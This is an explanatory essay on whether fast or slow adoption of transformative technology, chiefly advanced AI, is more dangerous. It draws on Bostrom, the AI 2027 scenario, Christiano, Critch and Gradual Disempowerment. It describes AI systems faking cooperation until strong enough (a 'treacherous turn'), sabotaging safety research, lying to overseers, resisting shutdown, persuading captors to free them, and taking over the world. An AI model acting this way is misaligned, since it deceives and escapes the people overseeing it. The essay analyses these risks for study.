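# Fast and Slow Adoption of Transformative Technology and Their Risks

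## What makes a transition fast or slow

A transformative technology is one that could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether the danger of such a technology depends on how quickly people, firms and states adopt it. Most of their examples involve advanced AI, computer programs that would reproduce a human brain, or machines that could build copies of themselves.

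The usual standard for calling a technology transformative comes from the literature on AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, edited by Leo (2022), applies the same standard to developments of any kind.

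Matching the Industrial Revolution is a high bar. Loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has made the comparison sound smaller than it is, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, rank electricity and the internal combustion engine below the Industrial Revolution because neither changed measures of human well-being as sharply. They count nuclear weapons as transformative in a narrower sense, because of how they changed war and diplomacy. In their account, all these cases involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources.

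Karnofsky also gave a more detailed test. One way to pass it is for AI systems to be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. A system that could do all that work but that nobody used would pass this test without having brought about a transition.

### Invention, improvement and adoption

That gap is the reason for separating invention, improvement and adoption. Invention produces the first working version of a technology. Improvement makes it better or cheaper. Adoption happens as people, firms and states start to use it.

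Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, from a project with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, divide the sequence slightly differently, into invention, innovation and diffusion. Innovation here means turning an invention into a useful product, and diffusion means adoption. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, using the model to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

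A technology can improve and spread at quite different speeds. American farmers could buy tractors from 1910. According to *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020), the steepest fall in tractor prices, adjusted for quality, came before 1920, but few farmers responded. They bought tractors rapidly between 1935 and 1948, when prices were about constant and quality had nearly stopped rising, because farmhands' wages had risen enough to make a labour-saving machine worth buying. With software, adoption can come before the improvement. An update to a program that a hundred million people already use may reach most of them within days.

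### Fast compared with what

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly every field, by how long it takes. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, he calls the transition slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The speed of the transition affects which responses are feasible.

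If what matters is whether institutions can respond, it is more useful to call a transition fast when it ends before they can notice and correct a problem, and slow otherwise, whatever its length. A two-year transition is fast for a parliament that needs five years to legislate, but slow for an aviation regulator that can ground a fleet in an afternoon. Even thirty years may be too short for institutions to respond if the harm stays hidden for the first twenty-five.

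The hard part for institutions may be noticing harms, because even those watching closely can be looking for the wrong ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harmful effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, had not materialised.

### The adoption curve

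Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, t0 is the date at which half of them have, and k sets how steep the curve is. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted curves of this family to the spread of hybrid seed among American farmers. He described each area by an origin (when adoption got going), a slope (how quickly it rose) and a ceiling (where it stopped). The formula above sets the ceiling at 100 percent. Stokey explains that adoption accelerates early on partly because wider use tends to improve a technology and lower the cost of adopting it. Adoption slows near the ceiling because few potential users are left.

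A legislature might notice a problem when adoption is at 10 percent and need five years to pass and enforce a law. How far adoption rises in that time is easiest to calculate using odds, the share of users divided by the share of non-users. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year. Going from 10 to 90 percent adoption multiplies the odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9.

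- If the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 40 years, five years is an eighth of it. The odds grow by a factor of 81^(1/8), or about 1.7, and the share is **about 16 percent** when the law bites.
- If the climb takes 4 years, the law arrives after one and a quarter climbs. The odds grow by a factor of 81^(5/4), or 243, and the share is **about 96 percent**.

Earlier warning helps only to a limited extent. In the four-year case, if the legislature had noticed the problem when the share was 1 percent, the share would still have reached about 71 percent by the time the law was in place. If the legislature had noticed at 10 percent, as before, but taken half as long to make the law, the share would have reached about 63 percent.

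The general formula shows why years alone are a poor guide. Call the response time R and the time from 10 to 90 percent T. The share when the response takes effect is then

1/(1 + 9^(1 - 2R/T))

and it depends only on the ratio of R to T. A treaty that takes fifty years, facing a technology that takes forty, does exactly as badly as a five-year law facing a four-year technology. Real technologies differ a great deal in T. Among twelve industrial innovations that Stokey reviews, the time until half of the firms had adopted ran from 0.9 years to 15.

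Near the bottom of the curve, growth is almost exponential, so we can describe it by its doubling time. At very low shares, the doubling time is about 6.3 years in the forty-year case and a little under eight months in the four-year case. Doubling times are even more useful for quantities such as economic output, which have no ceiling at 100 percent. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under agriculture and has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a thousand, which takes 150 years if it doubles every 15 years and ten weeks if it doubles every week.

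The adoption curve measures the number of users, but some dangers hardly depend on that number. One is a takeover, in which a single actor or system, human or machine, gains control that the rest of the world cannot reverse. This could in principle happen while the adoption share is still close to zero, if one project pulls far enough ahead. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to give complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

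### Two extreme outcomes

Resource conversion means turning large parts of the Earth or the solar system into machinery, energy collectors or computers. In a scenario Bostrom described in 2002, a superintelligent machine is asked to solve a mathematical problem and does so by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Coerced participation occurs when people adopt a technology because someone forces them to, or because refusing has become too damaging. An accountant, for example, might prefer not to use AI. But her clients expect answers overnight because every rival firm provides them, the tax office accepts only returns prepared by an approved system, and her insurer will not cover work that no AI has checked. She can refuse only by giving up her profession, even though nobody has threatened her.

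Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that an attempt to eliminate electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and trade depend on it. This example is mild because most people are happy with that dependence. The worry is about dependence on technologies that people would reject if they still could.

### Three technologies and their present state

**Advanced AI** is the only one of the three that many people already use in some form. It has not yet changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but it has begun to contribute to its own improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are a reason for some caution because Anthropic used its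 own models to make the ratings.

A **brain emulation**, also called an upload, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation need only give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up.

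Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit fly brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $100 in recent work on fish larvae, down from about $16,500 per neuron for the first wiring diagram, of a roundworm. Recording neural activity is further behind. No method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Large computer clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons, so for now emulation is limited more by data than by processing power.

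The near-term claims are mostly about small animals. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion article to the 2025 report, the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, while mice and humans would need enormous investment. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems presented a model of a fly's brain connected to a simulated body, and it plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that the fly brain model came from an earlier published paper and that the company had not released the new part.

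How much warning society would get before the first human brain emulation depends on which prerequisite is met last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 scenarios and found a median arrival date of 2064, assuming emulation arrives at all. In 56 percent of the scenarios, computing power came last. Society would then have plenty of notice, because emulations of smaller animals would come first. In 35 percent, neuroscience came last, and a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress. There might also be an overhang, a stock of unused inputs (in this case computers) that lets a new capability spread at once. Sandberg warned that the model's inputs were largely his own guesses, so the percentages deserve less weight than the reasoning about warning time.

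A 2026 memo concludes that human brain emulation probably could not arrive in time to matter for the transition to advanced AI. Without advanced AI, the memo puts emulation decades away. Even with it, the work would probably take at least a year, because laboratories would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a brain. The memo roughly estimates that each emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. If that is anywhere near right, emulation would not be adopted quickly even once it was invented.

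**Self-replicating machinery** can build copies of itself from available materials. Living cells do this, so physics evidently permits it, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of an artificial version in the 1940s. The RepRap project, which began in Britain in 2005, designed 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts, but people still supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. No one has built a general-purpose machine that makes a complete working copy of itself from raw materials without such help. The idea attracts attention because the number of machines could keep doubling. If one machine and all its descendants each made a copy every year, there would be about a thousand after ten years and about a billion after thirty.

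### Four positions on speed

State risk is danger that accumulates the longer a society stays at a given level of technology, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. Step risk is danger that comes from advancing to a new level. Moving faster shortens a society's exposure to state risk but may increase step risk.

Some writers think a fast transition is more dangerous because it is over before anyone can correct a mistake. Others reply that a slow transition can end just as badly, since competition and growing dependence can lead a society by small steps to an outcome few of its members wanted. Less worried writers expect adoption to be gradual, as it was for earlier technologies, leaving time to fix what goes wrong. Still others argue that delay is also risky, because a society that waits stays exposed to dangers that better technology might end.

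## The case that a fast transition is the greater danger

The worry about speed is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and was in favour of it. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though he noted that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

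In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He doubted that people could keep such an intelligence under control. He asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, able to communicate only with captors who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for the captors is nearly two years for the prisoner. Given enough time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely think of advice that would look helpful to the captors and also happen to set him free.

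Bostrom developed these ideas into a systematic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a slow transition, governments could try several approaches, train experts and negotiate. In a moderate one, they would have some chance to react but little time to test anything or build agreement. In a fast one, the outcome would depend almost entirely on earlier preparations, and people might lose before anyone noticed anything unusual. A fast transition also makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the leader may be far beyond the human level while its nearest rival is still close to it. Bostrom added that an AI system's good behaviour might be little evidence of good aims. A system with the wrong aims could cooperate while it was weak, because cooperating served those aims, and stop once it was strong enough to win, a change he called the "treacherous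 turn".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the case most starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, so they cannot simply choose a system's aims or inspect them afterwards. They argue that developers must work out their safety methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work on the first attempt with a system that could. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve for repairs.

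### The argument in steps

The general argument runs as follows:

1. People find most errors in a new technology by using it, seeing what goes wrong and changing the design.
2. A fast transition leaves time for few such rounds of correction, or none.
3. The first actor to pull ahead, whether a firm, a state or an AI system, may face nobody able to check it.
4. Whatever mistakes or aims that actor has by then become permanent.

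Only the claim about rounds of correction is purely about speed. The number of rounds is roughly the length of the transition divided by the time it takes to find a fault, fix it and test the fix. If a round takes six months, a ten-year transition allows twenty, a one-year transition allows two, and a one-month transition allows none. If each round has a one-in-five chance of exposing a particular flaw, the chance that the flaw is still hidden is 64 percent after two rounds and about 1 percent (0.8^20) after twenty.

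This calculation assumes that people have a fair chance of finding a flaw before it does irreversible harm. That assumption fails in a treacherous turn, where a system behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Each round then has almost no chance of exposing the flaw, so twenty rounds are hardly better than two. The calculation also holds the length of a round fixed, although capable AI systems might help people find flaws sooner. If the transition and the corrections both run ten times faster, the number of rounds stays the same.

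Pulling ahead depends only partly on speed. A lead of a few months is worth more when capability is growing quickly, and Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether such a lead could be enough to take over the world. But a firm or state could also pull ahead slowly, by growing larger than all its rivals. Whether the outcome is permanent depends not on speed but on having enough power to stop anyone from reversing it, so a dictatorship that took sixty years to build a perfect security service would be as hard to remove as one that took six months.

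Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the first attempt is also mostly about how powerful a system is. However gradually developers proceed, at some point they will run the first system strong enough to defeat them. Going slowly helps if weaker systems provide good evidence of how that system will behave. People who expect good evidence tend to think a slow transition would be fairly safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the evidence to be poor and want a worldwide halt.

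The usual explanation for why an actor with the wrong aims might harm people is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. A system that tries to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and computers take land, metal and energy. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't prove theorems once it is off. The system need not hate anyone who is in the way; its behaviour only has to tend towards gathering resources. The argument is strongest for aims with no natural stopping point, because a system with a modest, finite task could in principle finish it and stop.

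### A worked case: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed story of a fast transition. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By March 2027 its model Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human. By September, 300,000 copies of the next model, Agent-4, work at about 50 times human speed and make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

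In the scenario, correction starts to fail well before anyone loses control. Human researchers already need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. OpenBrain's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it rewards honesty reliably only where the company can check the answers. Agent-4 therefore ends up driven to do research and gain knowledge and influence, but with no real commitment to the rules its developers wrote. Gathering information and resources helps so often during training that it becomes an aim in itself.

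The safety team does get some warnings. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it does better at some AI safety research, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often represents ideas such as deception and takeover, but the probes also give false alarms, so the evidence is inconclusive. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes. The table lists the events in both futures as the AI Futures Project tells them.

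| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The committee votes to continue, and officials soon accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends | The committee votes to slow down, then adds more executives and officials and keeps control of the AI |
| The suspect system | Agent-4 stays in use and secretly designs Agent-5 to serve it | Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down |
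| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Machines gain physical power | AI-run industrial zones spread in 2028 and make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Similar zones start in February 2028, with a million robots a month projected by mid-year |
| US–China deal | In 2029 the two countries' AI systems create a joint successor that serves neither country | In July 2028 the American system reports its bargain to the White House, while the Chinese system deceives its own government |
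| People | In mid-2030 biological weapons kill almost everyone, and drones kill the survivors | Most people live on a basic income amid great inequality, and a world government forms under American control |
| Land | Factories and solar panels cover prairies and icecaps, and later data centres and laboratories reshape the Earth's surface | People keep the Earth and begin to settle the solar system |
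| Remaining danger | People have already lost everything | The committee may keep its power for good, or the researchers may have missed a flaw |

In the slowdown, superintelligence arrives only about four months later than in the race, and the robot build-up begins no later. The important difference is that OpenBrain gets through one more round of correction while it can still switch off Agent-4, the suspect system. It cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions older copies in isolation. Unable to agree on a story, the copies contradict one another. Their replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research only 20-fold, against 70-fold for Agent-4. It still has the wrong aims, but it reasons in English that people can read, so it cannot plot for long without someone noticing.

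In the race ending, by contrast, Agent-5 takes over patiently. It puts reliability ahead of speed because it loses very little by settling space a few years later, while one early mistake could allow people to stop it. *AI 2027* suggests that December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. The killing comes two and a half years later, after AI has cured most diseases and ended poverty. People grow more confident with every quiet week. The damage comes from the speed of research in late 2027, and nobody has a chance to correct anything during the long calm that follows.

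The slower ending is still dangerous. Safer-4 is the first superintelligence on this path, and AI systems have written most of its tests and most of the argument that it is safe. The researchers know they have only one attempt. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. In the deal between the two countries' AI systems, the Chinese system, which has no concern for people, gets a share of the resources in space.

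Even if Safer-4 works as intended, the Oversight Committee holds something close to a decisive strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project finds it plausible either that the committee would hand its power back to democratic institutions or that some members would use the AI to end democracy permanently. They could do this through an ordinary coup, using AI that obeys them perfectly. A slower transition might give legislators time to divide control of the AI among more people, but four extra months would probably not be enough.

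The race ending of *AI 2027* was written first and judged the most plausible. The slowdown ending came from a search for the likeliest path from the same starting point on which people stay in control, so the contrast between the endings is not a test of slowing down. *AI 2027* prefers the vote to slow down but does not recommend the rest of that path, and concedes that it relies on optimistic technical assumptions. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race the only realistic ending and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

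Thomas Larsen and his co-authors on the scenario have since argued for a much longer slowdown. Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group proposes an international deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. A decade would allow many more rounds of correction, at least for flaws that become apparent.

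### How the forecast has held up

*AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, so its predictions can be checked. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65 percent figure averages the results by category, because seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concern computing power. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Results also varied considerably between predictions. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

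The scenario wrongly has OpenBrain leading its rivals by three to nine months. The authors estimate that the top American companies were no more than two months apart. A smaller lead makes it less likely that one company escapes every check. But it may also make it harder for a company to stop and fix a problem, since the main argument against a pause in the story is that a rival is close behind.

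In the original story, the climb from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes most of 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A further adjustment for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A two-year climb would allow about four six-month rounds of correction instead of two. If each round had a one-in-five chance of exposing a given flaw, the flaw would still have about a 41 percent chance of staying hidden through all four.

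The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his date by a similar amount. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update from the project moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

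These changes are large compared with the length of the transition itself, so any particular date deserves little weight. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* allowed for wide uncertainty from the beginning. Its website gives 2027 as the team's single most likely year, with somewhat later median dates, and notes that the year of rapid progress might plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. The transition could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks, too short for almost any institution to respond, to five years, long enough for a legislature to pass a law.

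### A scenario is not evidence

Even a carefully written story does not show that its events will happen, and adding detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If it depends on ten events, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

Lifland accepts the point about detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, he said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. Vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through the details to produce specific hypotheses is useful, even if any one of them is improbable. The grading exercise gives this view some support, because nobody could have calculated a pace of 65 percent from a warning that AI might progress quickly.

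The scenario in AI 2027 is one of many that were explored, and the underlying argument doesn't depend on details such as the leaked memo or the 6–4 vote. If a dozen different routes lead to a takeover, the low odds of each one are less reassuring.

That reply is weaker when the objection is to a premise that the routes share. One such premise is that AI systems will speed up AI research many times over, even though they need scarce computing power to run experiments. Another is that training will give them harmful aims that developers fail to detect. A third is that greater intelligence will let them take control of factories and armies, despite resistance from people who start with nearly all of both. If one of these premises is false, most of the routes fail together, so describing more routes adds little support.

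Critics have challenged the premise about research speed most directly. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a forum post, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. The growing share of research that Anthropic credits to Claude makes that prediction look less safe, but a larger share of the work does not necessarily mean faster research. The AI Futures Project found that, at the end of 2025, the speed-up of AI research was behind its forecast. Anthropic's technical staff had given a median estimate in a survey that AI doubled their coding speed, but the project thought this implied a much smaller gain for research as a whole, because faster coding does not supply more computers for experiments. Those figures are now old for this field, but the story requires a speed-up of about 50-fold by September 2027.

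## The case that a slow transition can end just as badly

If AI never speeds up research 50-fold, the events of *AI 2027* will not happen on anything like its schedule. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control anyway, over years or decades and without a fight. Firms, voters and governments would hand over one job after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back.

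*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument most fully. It calls people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper asks why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people, so each has to keep enough of them fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than voting or shopping. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

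In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the more complicated work around them. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave much less for people to move into. Businesses would still serve whoever had money, but fewer of their customers would be ordinary workers.

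Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, which limited its harm. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without healthy human followers. A minor example is Sydney, a moody, hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but it has survived partly because AI models reproduce it easily. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

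People could get richer throughout this process. Suppose they control all the wealth in an economy at the start, and their wealth grows by 3 percent a year while the total grows by 10 percent. After fifty years they would be more than four times as rich but control less than 4 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Critics have focused on the fact that this kind of calculation doesn't specify who controls the other 96 percent.

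### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The argument about states draws the most on history. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on a productive workforce for taxes and the general population for soldiers. This gave rulers reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies were under this pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues write that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies two generations later.

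In a democracy that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, AI could gradually replace workers. Wages would shrink and the profits of AI companies would grow, so the treasury would tax profits instead. This might do no harm at first, since the government might have more money than ever and would pay an income to people who had lost their jobs. But the state would no longer rely mainly on taxes from the citizens it now supports, so the finance minister would lose little if the schools got worse, and a great deal if one of a handful of companies moved abroad.

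Next, the government automates its army because neighbouring countries are automating theirs. It buys autonomous weapons and surveillance systems and employs fewer soldiers and police. Until now even a dictator has needed people to carry out his orders, and people can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that always obey remove that check, and good surveillance lets the police stop a protest before it starts. Officials also use AI to draft and interpret laws, which become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI of their own.

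Elections would still take place, and politicians may want to respect the results. But a government that ignored the results would no longer risk a tax revolt, a general strike or a mutiny. Citizens would rely on habit, law and the goodwill of whoever ran the machines.

The nearest real cases are "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer work. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is a high-income country. Many Saudis live comfortably but cannot vote their government out, so their position is closer to relative disempowerment.

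Good institutions may outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its experience is weak evidence about a state that needs none of those things.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between the economy, the state and culture, so a healthy state may fail to rein in a failing economy, and a healthy culture may fail to rein in the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with much larger profits. Fixing one system can also create a problem in another. If the state replaces lost wages, households come to depend on it just as it has less reason to respond to their interests. If officials regulate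 AI-made culture, they gain power over what voters believe.

This is a good reason not to assume that the three systems will correct one another, but it does not show that they will make one another worse. All three start out reasonably sound, and the same links could keep them that way. Decline is likely only if something keeps pushing in the same direction.

### Measurement, competition and selection

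*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way this could happen. AI trained by trial and error is best at goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can train a system to reduce reported crime much more easily than actual crime. At first, both fall. Later, the system also lowers reports by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. People notice some of these tricks and choose better measures, but eventually the arrangement becomes too complex for them to judge, so they use AI to choose the measures too. Human reasoning about what sort of society to build has less and less effect.

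Christiano's second story ends in a sudden breakdown. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence can gain it by scoring well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Such systems may behave usefully for years. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes some automated services to fail, which causes others to fail. Once society can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems gain nothing more by cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order one day and find that no person or machine carries it out.

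The first story could happen without any system seeking power. The second resembles the treacherous turn, spread across a whole economy, and its breakdown is so dangerous only because people have spent years becoming dependent on machines. A transition could therefore proceed slowly for thirty years and then end in a week.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Firms that leave more decisions to the software grow faster, and the rest have to copy them or fall behind. Soon, mostly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, and Critch calls this network a "production web". The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone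 enjoys cheap goods. By the time people are sure the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Industry then gradually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, and the ending is the same both times. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon rejoins them. Likewise, fixing or shutting down one company would leave all the others under pressure. He also tells a version that takes less than two years, because he thinks the pattern matters more than its speed.

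Competition alone would not lead to the ending of Critch's story, though. A company whose AI did exactly what its shareholders wanted could automate just as fully, and its shareholders would presumably want to stay alive. Critch's companies go wrong because their real objectives are networks of numbers, tuned for productivity, that nobody can read. So his story also requires AI whose aims differ from its owners', or harms that no single owner has enough reason to prevent.

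*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) made an earlier, more general argument about selection. It considers futures in which competition keeps producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. In one, "mindless outsourcers" become more competitive by buying arithmetic, language and even decisions about their own lives from specialised programs, until no conscious thought is left. Bostrom later called such a world a "Disneyland with no children".

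Bostrom said there was no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution would take this course by default. If it would, he thought humanity could escape only by controlling its own evolution through a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. That remedy comes close to the decisive strategic advantage that people worried about fast transitions most want to prevent.

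### Why people might not stop it

Many people would probably foresee at least part of this. Kulveit and colleagues think people might still fail to stop it, because anyone who holds back is at a disadvantage. A firm that insists on human oversight loses customers to one that does not, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind its rivals. The researchers propose measures such as taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the outcome altogether.

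Delegation may also become hard to undo. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared large-scale use of AI to taking on 100 billion employees. Those "employees" would make up almost everyone doing anything in the world. They would not want to reverse the change, and together they could prevent it.

Tom Davidson made the most detailed case against the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI invest on their behalf. Governments can also tax whatever AI systems earn. Davidson accepts that this could leave most people with little power. But he sees no reason why the leaders of the main AI companies and governments should lose theirs, as long as their AI is aligned, meaning it does what they want. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and they could agree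 to avoid the danger after truthful AI advisers warned them of it. He guesses that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Critch's estimate is far more pessimistic. In 2024 he estimated an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Neither estimate comes from a model or a dataset, so they mainly show that informed people disagree widely.

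Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but weaker against the claim that a slow transition can end badly, because permanent rule by a few dozen people would also be a takeover, even though the winners would be human.

People can also own something without controlling it. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he does not decide how to spend it. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a similar example from Beren Millidge: the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and someone who lives entirely on investments, unlike a worker, has no wages to fall back on if those investments are lost. English history is weak evidence that rulers give up power quietly, though, because the kings noticed what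 was happening, and Charles I fought a war over his powers and was executed.

Agreement among leaders might be harder than Davidson expects, since there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperating. Some leaders might accept wealth and power for their own lifetimes and leave everything after that to the machines. Davidson himself built a stronger version of the argument, with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term danger. They come to accept AI systems that pursue worthless aims of their own, partly because believing this is acceptable excuses what they are already doing.

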